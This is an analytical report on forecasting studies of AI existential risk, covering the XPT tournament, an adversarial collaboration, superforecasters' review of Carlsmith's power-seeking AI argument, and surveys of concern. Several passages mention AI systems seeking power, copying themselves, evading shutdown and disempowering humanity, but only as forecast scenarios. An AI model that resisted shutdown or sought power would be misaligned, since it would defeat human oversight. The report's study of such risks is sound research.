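When asked to assume that AGI arrives by 2070, both groups gave higher estimates, but this closed only part of the gap between them. Extending the period by another century closed most of the remaining gap, which suggests that superforecasters expected any disaster to come later than specialists did. This evidence is weak because at most 23 specialists answered, and the follow-up questions did not define extinction in detail or specify that AI must be the cause. Over two centuries, extinction from other causes would add to both groups' estimates and bring the ratio between them closer to one.

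### How far the estimates moved

According to the institute's announcement, few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, concludes that neither side materially changed the other's views over four months of discussion. The researchers had too few early answers to measure change on the short-range questions, but they had a proper baseline for the risk questions.

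On AI extinction by 2100, the medians did move. Karger gave these figures to Rodriguez and Harris:

| AI extinction by 2100 | First stage | End of tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| AI specialists | 6% | 3% |
| Gap in percentage points | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| Ratio | 12 | 7.9 |

The gap between the two medians more than halved in percentage points, but the specialists' median was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Both medians fell, and the gap narrowed because the specialists' fell by more. If the specialists' arguments had persuaded many superforecasters, the superforecasters' median should have risen.

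The specialists may have lowered their estimates because the superforecasters persuaded some of them. Karger suggests that news during those months may also have reassured them, because people were paying more attention to AI safety. A change in who was answering could also have lowered the median. The superforecasters' median fell by about 25% over the whole tournament, but counting only those who answered the follow-up survey lowered it by about 40%. A shift of this size can therefore occur without anyone being persuaded.

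Karger reports that the convergence was statistically significant at the 5% level, but he does not put much weight on that result because the calculation treats the forecasts as independent, and teammates had been reading each other's arguments for months. He also reports some convergence on AI extinction by 2050 and on total extinction, though large gaps remained there too.

Reviewers for The Unjournal, which organises public reviews of research, wanted a fuller statistical analysis in the institute's original report. The published reviews include *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024). The Unjournal later used an AI model to compare the original report with the journal version. According to that comparison, some changes might reflect the reviews, but the authors had not acted on several larger suggestions, including the request for more statistical measures and inference.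 In a comment under the institute's announcement, The Unjournal acknowledged that the comparison could be wrong or the suggested changes unwarranted, and invited the authors to reply.

The superforecasters' lower final estimate is much less informative about the conjecture than it looks. They ended well below the specialists, as the lower-estimate claim predicts, but they had started even further below them as a ratio. Their median fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, and studying the arguments may not account for all of that drop, since there was no comparison group of superforecasters who skipped the debate. The results support the convergence claim even less, because after four months the two groups had not come together and superforecasters still disagreed among themselves.

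The XPT ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which might have made its participants more worried. Astral Codex Ten considered this objection in 2023. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus had raised their estimate of an AI catastrophe from 6% to 15% since the tournament, and a proportional rise would have taken the XPT superforecasters to about 5%. But when the institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, most did not want to change their forecasts. The 2026 median from LEAP's superforecasters was also close to the XPT's.

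### Who took part and who left

The institute contacted people in universities, companies and think tanks, and asked its contacts to pass on the invitation. About 500 people applied to take part as experts. Two analysts judged from publications and work history who counted as an expert, and a third settled disagreements. Karger calls the result a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to reach and willing to join, and he would not claim that it represents experts in general. Nuclear risk had only about ten specialists, while AI had more than the other fields because it had more questions.

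Many of the experts had links to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and counts reducing existential risk among its main priorities. About 42% of experts and 9% of superforecasters had attended one of the movement's meetups, according to a passage from the full report quoted in a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. Karger also acknowledged the link in his interview but gave no figures.

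Some experts may have joined the movement because they were already worried, and others may have picked up the same arguments and figures from each other. If so, the 80 experts provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, though going to a meetup doesn't make anyone's estimate wrong. They weren't simply repeating the movement's best-known estimates, however. Toby Ord, whose book on existential risk is influential in the movement, put the existential risk from nuclear war at 0.1%, and the tournament's nuclear specialists gave more than five times that for extinction alone.

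Selection could also have worked in the opposite direction. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend months forecasting them. Three superforecasters told him they wouldn't join because they thought the experts were wrong and expected to find the questions dull. If others declined for the same reasons, the superforecasters who took part were more worried than superforecasters generally. Karger is not very concerned about bias among the experts, because their estimates resemble those in earlier expert surveys. This is only partly reassuring, since those surveys also depended on who chose to answer.

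Another reader of the announcement gives the dropout rates as 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. Karger confirms that many more experts dropped out. If the rates apply to the 169 participants, about 39 experts and 72 superforecasters finished. But 78 superforecasters answered the follow-up survey, so either some dropouts still replied or the rates refer to a larger group that began the tournament.

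Karger considers the dropout a big problem for measuring how far opinions moved, but he trusts the final medians. The people who stayed hardly changed their minds, and he thinks those who left wouldn't have either, though nobody can check this. For a later study of nuclear risk, the institute chose to survey 100 experts instead of asking them to argue online for four months.

### Why debate changed so little

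Several participants blamed the format. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly. In an account quoted by Astral Codex Ten, he says he would rather have concentrated on a few central points, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Other participants described similar frustrations in comments on the announcement. One, whose dozen or so teammates were mostly anonymous, spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then waited so long for feedback that he had forgotten the details when it came. Another wanted to set up calls because he could not remember ever having a conversation in a comment thread in which both people changed their views.

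Karger read many of the exchanges as they happened. He thought some were excellent and others were like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". He says critics can always argue that participants should have engaged more, but that no earlier study of these risks got as much engagement from experts and superforecasters. He would still ask fewer questions next time and give the debates more structure. Weak engagement probably explains some of the result, but it can't easily explain why even the most active participants hardly moved. In a later project, 22 people spent much longer on AI alone, and their views also converged very little.

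The groups' reliance on different kinds of evidence seems more important. Where there were good records, they mostly agreed. Their estimates of extinction from asteroids and other natural causes were nearly identical, and so were their forecasts of global warming. History suggests a roughly 20% chance of the kind of natural plague in question by 2100, while specialists estimated 8% and superforecasters 4%. Alexander concludes that the groups seriously disagreed only about things that have never happened, such as a global nuclear war or an AI-caused disaster.

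Without a record of the event itself, each side had to choose which past cases were relevant. McCluskey found that many superforecasters compared recent progress in AI with decades of disappointed hopes for the technology, and remembered that the internet had added less to economic growth than its enthusiasts had predicted. Someone who starts from that history has good reason to doubt a forecast of catastrophe, but it will seem almost irrelevant to someone who thinks AI differs in kind from earlier technologies. Neither can refute the other with another fact about AI. One man doubted that an AI could understand causality, and McCluskey made some progress with him by pointing him to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. But McCluskey suspected that the man had other objections they never discussed.

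Each side also had doubts about the other's expertise. Karger remembers an expert citing Ord's estimates and a superforecaster replying that these were one philosopher's opinions, not evidence. McCluskey thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the specialists he met, and he did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. He saw only a small part of the tournament, so his impression may not hold for the AI specialists as a whole. Alexander complains that many participants in both groups had probably never encountered the arguments about AI extinction before and had too little time to absorb them.

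Distrust would explain why people ignored each other's numbers, since you have no reason to move towards an estimate if you think its author has no special insight. It explains less well why they ignored each other's arguments, which a reader can assess without trusting the writer. The tournament also didn't show which group deserved more trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on the questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

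Another possibility is that participants brought a general optimism or pessimism to every question. Those who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for biological and nuclear risk. Such a temperament would be hard to change through debate, because no single argument about AI would address it. The similar ratios for AI and nuclear extinction fit this explanation, but the agreement on asteroids counts against it, since general pessimists should have given higher estimates for asteroids too.

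Perhaps the groups differed mainly in how well they expected people and governments to handle man-made dangers. A group that expected them to do worse would give higher estimates for AI and nuclear war but not for asteroids. Karger also points out that the risks themselves may be connected, because advanced AI could make biological and nuclear disasters more likely. He thinks we can't tell from the data whether the estimates reflect a real connection between the risks or a difference in temperament.

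In the journal paper, Karger and colleagues offer a psychological explanation for the lack of movement. They find it puzzling if participants were ideal Bayesian reasoners, who revise their probabilities in proportion to the evidence. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that such reasoners cannot knowingly go on disagreeing if they share the same starting assumptions. The lack of movement is less puzzling if participants were ordinary people who looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on questions whose results would never embarrass them. As evidence, Karger and colleagues report that strong proponents of AI risk made especially extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. These proponents also overestimated how worried other people were about AI in the long run.

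This fits what is known about forecasting without feedback, but sincere belief could also explain the pattern. Someone who sincerely expects AI to look unremarkable for some years and become dangerous later would give ordinary short-range forecasts and extreme long-range ones. Karger made a similar point in his interview, observing that a flat line and an exponential curve look much alike at the beginning. The lack of feedback also protects sceptics. A superforecaster who said 0.0001% for 2030 risked as little embarrassment as a specialist who said 0.02%, because both thought survival until then was almost certain.

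## Small groups that studied the AI argument in depth

Critics of the XPT suspected that its participants had too little time to think about AI. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested this with a smaller study, in which 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI had eight weeks to discuss only that subject. Around the same time, two other groups of forecasters worked through the same long report on AI risk and reached very different estimates.

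### The adversarial collaboration

The institute's study was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents must describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes two groups of 11. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT and had explained their forecasts well. The "concerned" group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. The institute expected all of them to put the risk above 10%, and staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that paid for the study, had recommended many of them.

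The institute chose people for their opinions, so the initial gap between the groups is not evidence about superforecasters or experts in general. The study can only show whether people who start far apart move closer together.

Participants estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, defined as either extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse counted as unrecoverable if, for at least a million years, the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below one million. This narrow definition excludes a scenario in which AI systems take permanent control of the world but leave billions of people alive and the economy growing.

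The sceptics prepared by reading *Most Important Century*, a series by Holden Karnofsky, and other material on AI risk that Open Philanthropy staff recommended. Most of them also attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists, including one from the AI company DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The pairs summarised each other's views and looked for questions that might change their minds, then continued the discussion on an online forum. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

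| Chance of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.1% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The concerned group's median estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end. The most worried sceptic finished at 2%, just below the least worried member of the concerned group.

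Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but the debate may have had little influence on this. Three of the six, including one who went from 60% to 30%, said they changed their estimates because governments and the public had started to pay attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out. Only one gave a reason that sounds like an argument from the discussions, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

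Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the lack of movement. At the end, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and each group described its opponents' case much as the opponents had. The concerned group knew that the sceptics thought extinction would require many things to go wrong and gave theoretical arguments little weight without real examples. The sceptics knew that the concerned group worried about fast progress and careless competition between developers. They also understood "instrumental convergence", the idea that gaining resources and avoiding being shut down would be useful to AI systems with very different goals.

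The sceptics' account of the concerned group's case apparently left out part of it, the argument that survival would itself require many things to go right. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed the omission. It could matter a great deal, because people who expect either survival or disaster by default will ask for a complete story of how the other outcome could happen, and will find that story improbable. But the full report quotes only one participant making this argument, so the sceptics may have left out a point they rarely heard. Rosenberg and colleagues also accept that people may be able to summarise an argument without fully understanding it.

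Another commenter went further, arguing that long arguments about the future have a poor record, and that one that fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records is probably not good enough to be an exception. This is less convincing because the institute picked superforecasters who had already spent months in the XPT and still put the risk below 1%, so they were probably harder to persuade than most.

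### Where the groups came closer

Part of the disagreement might have been about the definition of existential catastrophe, which excludes a disaster that leaves a few million survivors in remote places. The institute therefore also asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median sceptic said 1% and the median concerned participant said 32%. The sceptics' figure was about ten times their estimate for existential catastrophe, so the likelihood of survivors did matter to them, but the two groups still disagreed widely.

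Their estimates were much closer when the institute asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over a thousand years. The set included extinction caused by AI, the loss of more than half the human population, and average well-being falling below 4 out of 10.

| Chance of at least one bad outcome from AI | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
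| Any time before 3023 | 30% | 40% |

The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to almost 40%, not 30%, because each row is a separate median.

Both groups expected people to build powerful AI, but the sceptics expected trouble to come later. Each group gave a probability of about 90% that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. Three sceptics said it would never happen. In follow-up calls and written comments, sceptics argued that some important tasks would still need people and that robots would lag behind software. They also gave a 20.4% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with the concerned group's 4%.

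But timing does not explain all of the disagreement, because the wider set of outcomes includes disasters from which humanity could recover. The median sceptic gave a 0.02% chance that AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 12%. But for a large fall in well-being caused by people misusing AI, the sceptics gave 4% and the concerned group 2%. Nearly all of the sceptics' 7.6% for this century must therefore come from outcomes short of extinction. Similar totals for the next thousand years do not necessarily mean that the groups agree about extinction over any period.

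### Measuring what would change someone's mind

The study mainly aimed to find cruxes that would resolve by 2030. Staff and participants came up with about 250 ideas. The institute turned 33 of them into questions for forecasts of about ten minutes each, and asked for forecasts that took more time on four questions, one of which ran to 2070.

For each question, participants gave the chance that the event would happen and their estimate of existential risk if it did. The researchers then worked out the estimate if it did not happen, because the two conditional estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the person's present one. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary forecaster, Alice, who puts the risk at 20%. She gives a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown, and would raise her estimate to 28% if that happened.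 If it doesn't happen, her estimate must be:

(20% − 0.35 × 28%) / 0.65 = 15.7%

Her estimate would rise by 8 percentage points or fall by 4.3. The average shift, weighted by probability, is about 5.6 points.

Almost any change by a sceptic would look trivial in percentage points, so the researchers used a logarithmic measure. It amounts to the share of a person's uncertainty that the answer to a question would remove on average. If someone gives an event probability p, her uncertainty is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Learning whether AI would cause a catastrophe would remove all of it. Alice's question would remove only about 2%, but the figures for some of the concerned group's best cruxes are close to that.

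The researchers also measured how far the answer to each question would narrow the gap between the sceptic and the concerned participant in each of the 121 possible pairs. The best question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The table gives the forecasts of the pair in the middle of the ranking, under the aliases Rosenberg and colleagues use.

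| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that METR reports these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | – |
| Risk estimate if it does | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk estimate if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

If METR reports these abilities, the gap will grow, because Yael will become much more worried and Blake will hardly react. If it does not, Yael will become less worried and the gap will shrink. To weight the two outcomes, the researchers used the geometric mean of the pair's odds, which gives a 22.17% chance of a positive report. The expected gap is then 0.2217 × 30.3 + 0.7783 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than now. On the logarithmic measure, learning the answer would remove 5.35% of the disagreement, which Rosenberg and colleagues convert to 1.2 points.

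Even this modest narrowing depends on whose forecast of the report is right. If Yael's 31.5% chance of a positive report is right, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because a consistent forecaster's possible future estimates must average to her present one. If Blake's 15% is right, the expected gap falls to 20.9 points. So the question narrows the gap on average only because Blake thinks a positive report is less likely than Yael does.

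The arithmetic also limits how much a crux can narrow a disagreement. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect a more than 10% chance of later raising that estimate above 1%. And as the Forecasting Research Institute points out in its summary, if a likely event would bring two people's estimates together, they would already disagree less.

Choosing the most informative question for each person gave slightly better results. That question would remove 9.5% of the median sceptic's uncertainty and 5.3% of the median concerned participant's. A 5.3% reduction is about what would come from a question with a 20% chance of lowering an estimate from 25% to 6% and an 80% chance of raising it to 30%. Both percentages are probably too high, because the researchers picked each person's best result from more than 30 mostly rushed forecasts.

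Each group's strongest crux for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' median would rise to 1% if the median XPT superforecaster came to put the probability of extinction from AI at 5% or more. The concerned group's median would fall to 6% if at least three of five named researchers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, halved their estimates. But seven of the nine sceptics who considered the alignment researchers' opinions said such a change wouldn't affect them at all. For the median pair, finding out what those researchers think in 2030 would be expected to widen the disagreement by about 10%.

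Panelists may have good reasons to follow their peers, because a sudden change in their peers' views probably means that those peers have learned something. But when panelists follow each other, their agreement is weaker evidence.

Participants disagreed about what some events would mean for existential risk. One such event was the world economy growing by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, to which the median concerned participant gave a 43% chance and the median sceptic 2%. Ten of the 22 participants said that such growth would make them more worried, eight said less worried, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought it would mean that AI had become dangerously powerful, and others that people had learned to control it.

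### Putting a probability on each step

Another way to locate a disagreement is to divide the argument into steps and ask for a probability at each one. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had set out the case in this form in a report called *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* It has six premises, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true, and all of them concern the period to 2070:

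1. **Timelines:** it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that have advanced abilities, make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what power would let them do.
2. **Incentives:** people have strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. **Alignment difficulty:** it is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use.
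4. **High-impact failures:** some of the systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion in damage.
5. **Disempowerment:** the problem grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. **Catastrophe:** this loss of power is an existential catastrophe.

Good Judgment, the company that runs Good Judgment Open, asked superforecasters to review the report and estimate the probability of each premise. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) describes the results. The forecasters first worked alone, then challenged one another on a shared platform, where other superforecasters added their own judgements. The forecasters made their final revisions in May 2023.

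| Premise | Panel median | Carlsmith | Panel, product so far | Carlsmith, product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 80% | 65% | 80% | 65% |
| Incentives | 90% | 80% | 72% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | 58% | 40% | 42% | 21% |
| High-impact failures | 25% | 65% | 10% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | 5% | 40% | 0.5% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | 40% | 95% | 0.2% | 5.1% |

Halfway through the argument, the panel was twice as pessimistic as Carlsmith. Its members thought it more likely than he did that people would be able to build such systems, would want to, and would find them hard to align. They were less pessimistic than he was about what would follow, especially disempowerment, to which he gave a probability eight times theirs. LEAP's superforecasters later showed a similar pattern, giving a high probability to serious harm from AI and a low one to catastrophe.

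The last premise is that a world in which people have lost power is an existential catastrophe. Unlike the others, it depends largely on ethics, and Carlsmith sees little reason to defer to forecasters on it. If the panel had given this premise 95%, as he did, the product of its medians would have risen from 0.2% to 0.5%.

The panel's overall estimate for the whole argument was 1%, about five times the product of its median estimates for the individual premises. This gap can arise even if every panelist was consistent, as an invented example with two premises shows.

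| Forecaster | Premise 1 | Premise 2, if premise 1 is true | Both true |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| B | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 8% |

All three forecasters multiply correctly. The product of the median answers is 1%, but the median of their products is 8%, because A and B doubt different premises. The product of the medians can also be the higher figure. If C had said 80% to both premises, it would be 64%, and the median of the products would still be 8%.

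Splitting an argument into steps can also distort the individual answers. Someone considering the fifth premise should imagine a world in which AI has already caused $1 trillion in damage, but may instead think about today's world and give too low a probability. People may also be reluctant to say 97% even when they believe it, and multiplying several cautious answers together gives a very small number. Good Judgment asked its forecasters whether their multiplied probabilities differed from their direct estimates for this reason. Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, complains that the framework may bias readers towards low estimates because it treats catastrophe as the outcome that needs explaining. He would rather ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. This is close to the argument missing from the sceptics'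 summary in the adversarial collaboration.

The 1% is a better guide to what the panel believed than the 0.2%, but it also depends on the deadline. In a second set of questions, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Multiplying these medians, with the same reservation as before, gives about 2.4%, which excludes any risk from AGI that arrives after 2070.

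Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only slightly in response. He did not find the superforecasters' written arguments very persuasive, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people think the risk is lower than he does. He became somewhat more sceptical of his own reasoning, since he would have grown more confident in it if the panel had given higher figures.

### Forecasters who gave high estimates

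Samotsvety (2022), a small group of forecasters with strong records, also studied Carlsmith's report and gave a much higher estimate. Eleven members' combined estimate was a 25% chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe happens before people build the kind of AI his first premise describes. This assumption makes the figure somewhat higher, because it excludes futures in which another disaster comes first. The 25% is the geometric mean of the members' odds after the highest and lowest answers were dropped, rather than a median. The members still disagreed widely after studying the report together, with individual answers ranging from 3% to 91.5%.

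Most members had read the report, though some who were short of time had only skimmed it or watched a presentation. They discussed it section by section over several weekly meetings. One of the group's founders had expected a lot of scepticism, but found that almost everyone put disempowerment by power-seeking AI by 2070 at 5% or more, and many at 10% or more. Good Judgment's superforecasters had the same report and the same deadline, and gave 1% for an existential catastrophe resulting from such disempowerment. Even without the disputed sixth premise, the product of their median estimates was only 0.5%.

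The two groups also answered similar questions about the risk if AGI arrives by 2070. Samotsvety gave a 38% chance of an existential catastrophe, compared with Good Judgment's 6%. Samotsvety's question covered any existential catastrophe caused by AI, while Good Judgment's covered only out-of-control AGI and stopped at 2200. These differences probably explain some of the gap, but they seem unlikely to explain a factor of six.

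Recruitment may explain more of the difference. Samotsvety's founders invited people who had been very accurate on public forecasting sites, mostly Good Judgment Open, and whose comments seemed sensible. Only a few were superforecasters. Others joined through social connections, which brought in more people from effective altruism. To see how much this mattered, the group calculated a separate estimate for the five members who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before they joined. They gave a 14% chance of AI takeover, compared with 25% for the whole group, but this was still many times the superforecasters' estimates.

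Those five gave an 86% chance of transformative AI by 2100, slightly more than the whole group's 81%, so they were not more sceptical about the technology in the long run. As in the other panels, the disagreement was mostly about whether powerful AI would lead to disaster. However, five people are too few to measure the movement's influence precisely, and several of them had become more involved in it since joining. Samotsvety also published the forecasts without the members' reasons, so a reader can't tell which of Carlsmith's later premises they found more convincing than the superforecasters did.

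In October 2024 Samotsvety published forecasts of a nearer and smaller disaster, in which AI directly kills more than a million people in a single year within the next ten years. The combined estimate was 10%, and the six individual estimates listed were 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The forecaster who estimated 40% gave a 40% chance of superintelligent AI within ten years, a 70% chance of a million deaths if it arrives, and a 20% chance if it does not (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4). This forecaster counted wars in which AI plays a large part, so the estimate covers much more than an AI takeover, and the group's 10% is not an update of its earlier 25%.

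### What depth of study changed

Of these studies, only the adversarial collaboration published estimates from before and after the period of study. Good Judgment's forecasters revised their answers after discussion, but they had read Carlsmith's report before giving their first ones. Samotsvety's members may have been worried about AI before they read it. The table shows how each panel was assembled.

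| Panel | How members came to take part | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, 2023 | Said below 1% in the XPT and argued well | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Concerned, 2023 | Recommended or known for work on AI, and expected to say above 10% | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% |
| Good Judgment, 2023 | Superforecasters who reviewed the report or joined the later discussion | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | 1% |
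| Samotsvety, 2022 | Invited for accuracy and sensible comments, some through friends | Misaligned AI takeover by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 25% |

Good Judgment's panel provides the best support here for the lower-estimate claim. Carlsmith does not say that its members were selected by opinion, and they still gave a low figure after engaging with a detailed version of the argument. But people who agree to review a report on AI risk may differ from other superforecasters, and nobody measured what they believed beforehand.

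Samotsvety's estimates are a problem for the convergence claim. If accurate forecasters can read the argument carefully and end up at either 1% or 25%, then accuracy and careful study aren't enough to produce agreement. Most of Samotsvety's members are not superforecasters, but defending the claim on that basis makes it depend heavily on the title. Many of them earned their records on Good Judgment Open, a site through which some people become superforecasters.

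After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the sceptics and the concerned group better understood why they disagreed and could explain most of each other's reasons. They found that they agreed about the arrival of powerful AI but not about how soon it would displace people or whether it would try to kill them. Many sceptics said that their own estimates were uncomfortably high. One saw no reason for policy to depend on whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%, since both were far too high.

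## Whether exposure to the arguments raises or lowers estimates

Specialists on AI risk usually give higher estimates than superforecasters. This may be because the arguments persuade people who study them, or because people who are already worried are more likely to study them. If the first explanation is right, superforecasters who studied the arguments should raise their estimates, which would make the lower estimates harder to defend. If the second is right, the specialists' higher median doesn't show how studying the arguments would change anyone else's estimate.

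### How selection can produce the gap

Suppose 900 people put AI risk at 0.5% and 100 people put it at 10%. Ten people from the first group and 50 from the second then go to work on the subject. Even if nobody changes their mind, the median estimate among these specialists is 10%, while the median among the original 1,000 people is 0.5%.

In this example a worried person is 45 times as likely to enter the field as an unworried one, but much weaker selection would produce the same median. If only 11 worried people had entered, they would still outnumber the ten unworried ones, and the median would still be 10%. A worried person would then be about ten times as likely to enter, which seems plausible for a field that people join mainly to prevent a catastrophe.

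Now suppose that 60 people enter the field at random and change their estimates only because of the arguments they study there. About 54 of them would start at 0.5% and six at 10%. The median would reach 10% only if 25 of the 54 raised their estimates to 10% after studying the arguments. A survey of the field would produce the same median in both cases. To distinguish the two cases, researchers would need to know what the specialists believed before they entered the field.

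Selection can even hide a fall in estimates. Suppose 100 people who put the risk at 10% study the arguments, and half of them decide it is 0.5% and move on to other work. Studying the arguments has lowered the group's average from 10% to 5.25%, but the median estimate among the 50 who stay in the field is still 10%.

The same reasoning applies to superforecasters. Forecasting tournaments may favour people who trust base rates (how often similar events have happened) and are slow to believe this time will be different. Suppose 400 of 1,000 volunteers think this way and put the risk from AI at 0.5%, while the other 600 give more weight to arguments about unprecedented events and put it at 10%. If the 20 most accurate are named superforecasters and 15 of them come from the first group, the superforecasters' median will be 0.5% and the volunteers' 10%, even if none of the 20 has looked at the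 arguments about AI.

We can't tell from either kind of selection which group is right. Some specialists may have entered the field because they recognised a sound argument early, and trusting base rates may turn out to be a good habit when forecasting AI too. But if selection explains the gap, agreement within either group is weaker evidence than it seems, since its members joined partly because of the outlook that leads to its answer.

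### Familiarity and concern among AI researchers

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested whether AI experts familiar with AI safety ideas are more worried. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About 10% replied, for a sample of 111.

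Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas, from "never heard of it" to "know it well". The ideas were the alignment problem, instrumental convergence, scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors) and coherent extrapolated volition (a proposal that AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed). Respondents also rated how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

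The better people knew instrumental convergence, the less they agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. The correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Some other differences were clearer. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought we could always turn off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 41% of those who knew less about it.

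Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it, but selection could explain the results just as well. AI safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, and most came from an AI safety fellowship. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. The safety researchers had chosen to work on AI safety and also knew its vocabulary best, so even this small group could produce much of the correlation between familiarity and concern.

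Knowing a term is also a poor measure of knowing the argument behind it. 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Yet 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what the term means.

In *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, Scott Alexander reported a stronger association among readers of his former blog, Slate Star Codex. Readers who knew little about AI risk tended to think it less important, with a correlation of 0.47. Alexander thought one likely reason was that people study the subject because they already think it matters, so he didn't take the correlation as evidence that learning about the risk makes people worry.

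### People who answered before and after

Some studies have recorded what people believed before they heard the arguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event in March 2026. Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes, then had a 35-minute conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who raised counterarguments, and then took questions. Soares and Kestin also ran the survey, which 89 of the roughly 180 attendees answered both before and after the event.

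Their median was in the 40–60% band before the event and the 60–80% band afterwards. The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people chose the same band both times, while 29 chose a higher one and six a lower one. How much people moved depended on how familiar they were with the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
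| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers moved most, which makes sense because people who already know an argument learn less from hearing it again. If superforecasters respond similarly, another talk would barely change the estimates of those who already know the subject. The fall in the experts' estimates comes from only two people, so it doesn't support any conclusion.

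The answers from before the event are better evidence of selection. People who knew little about the subject already gave estimates about as high as those of people who knew a lot, probably because an alarming title attracted newcomers who were already worried. The survey had no comparison group, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who had just heard a case for extinction may have felt some pressure to give a higher estimate.

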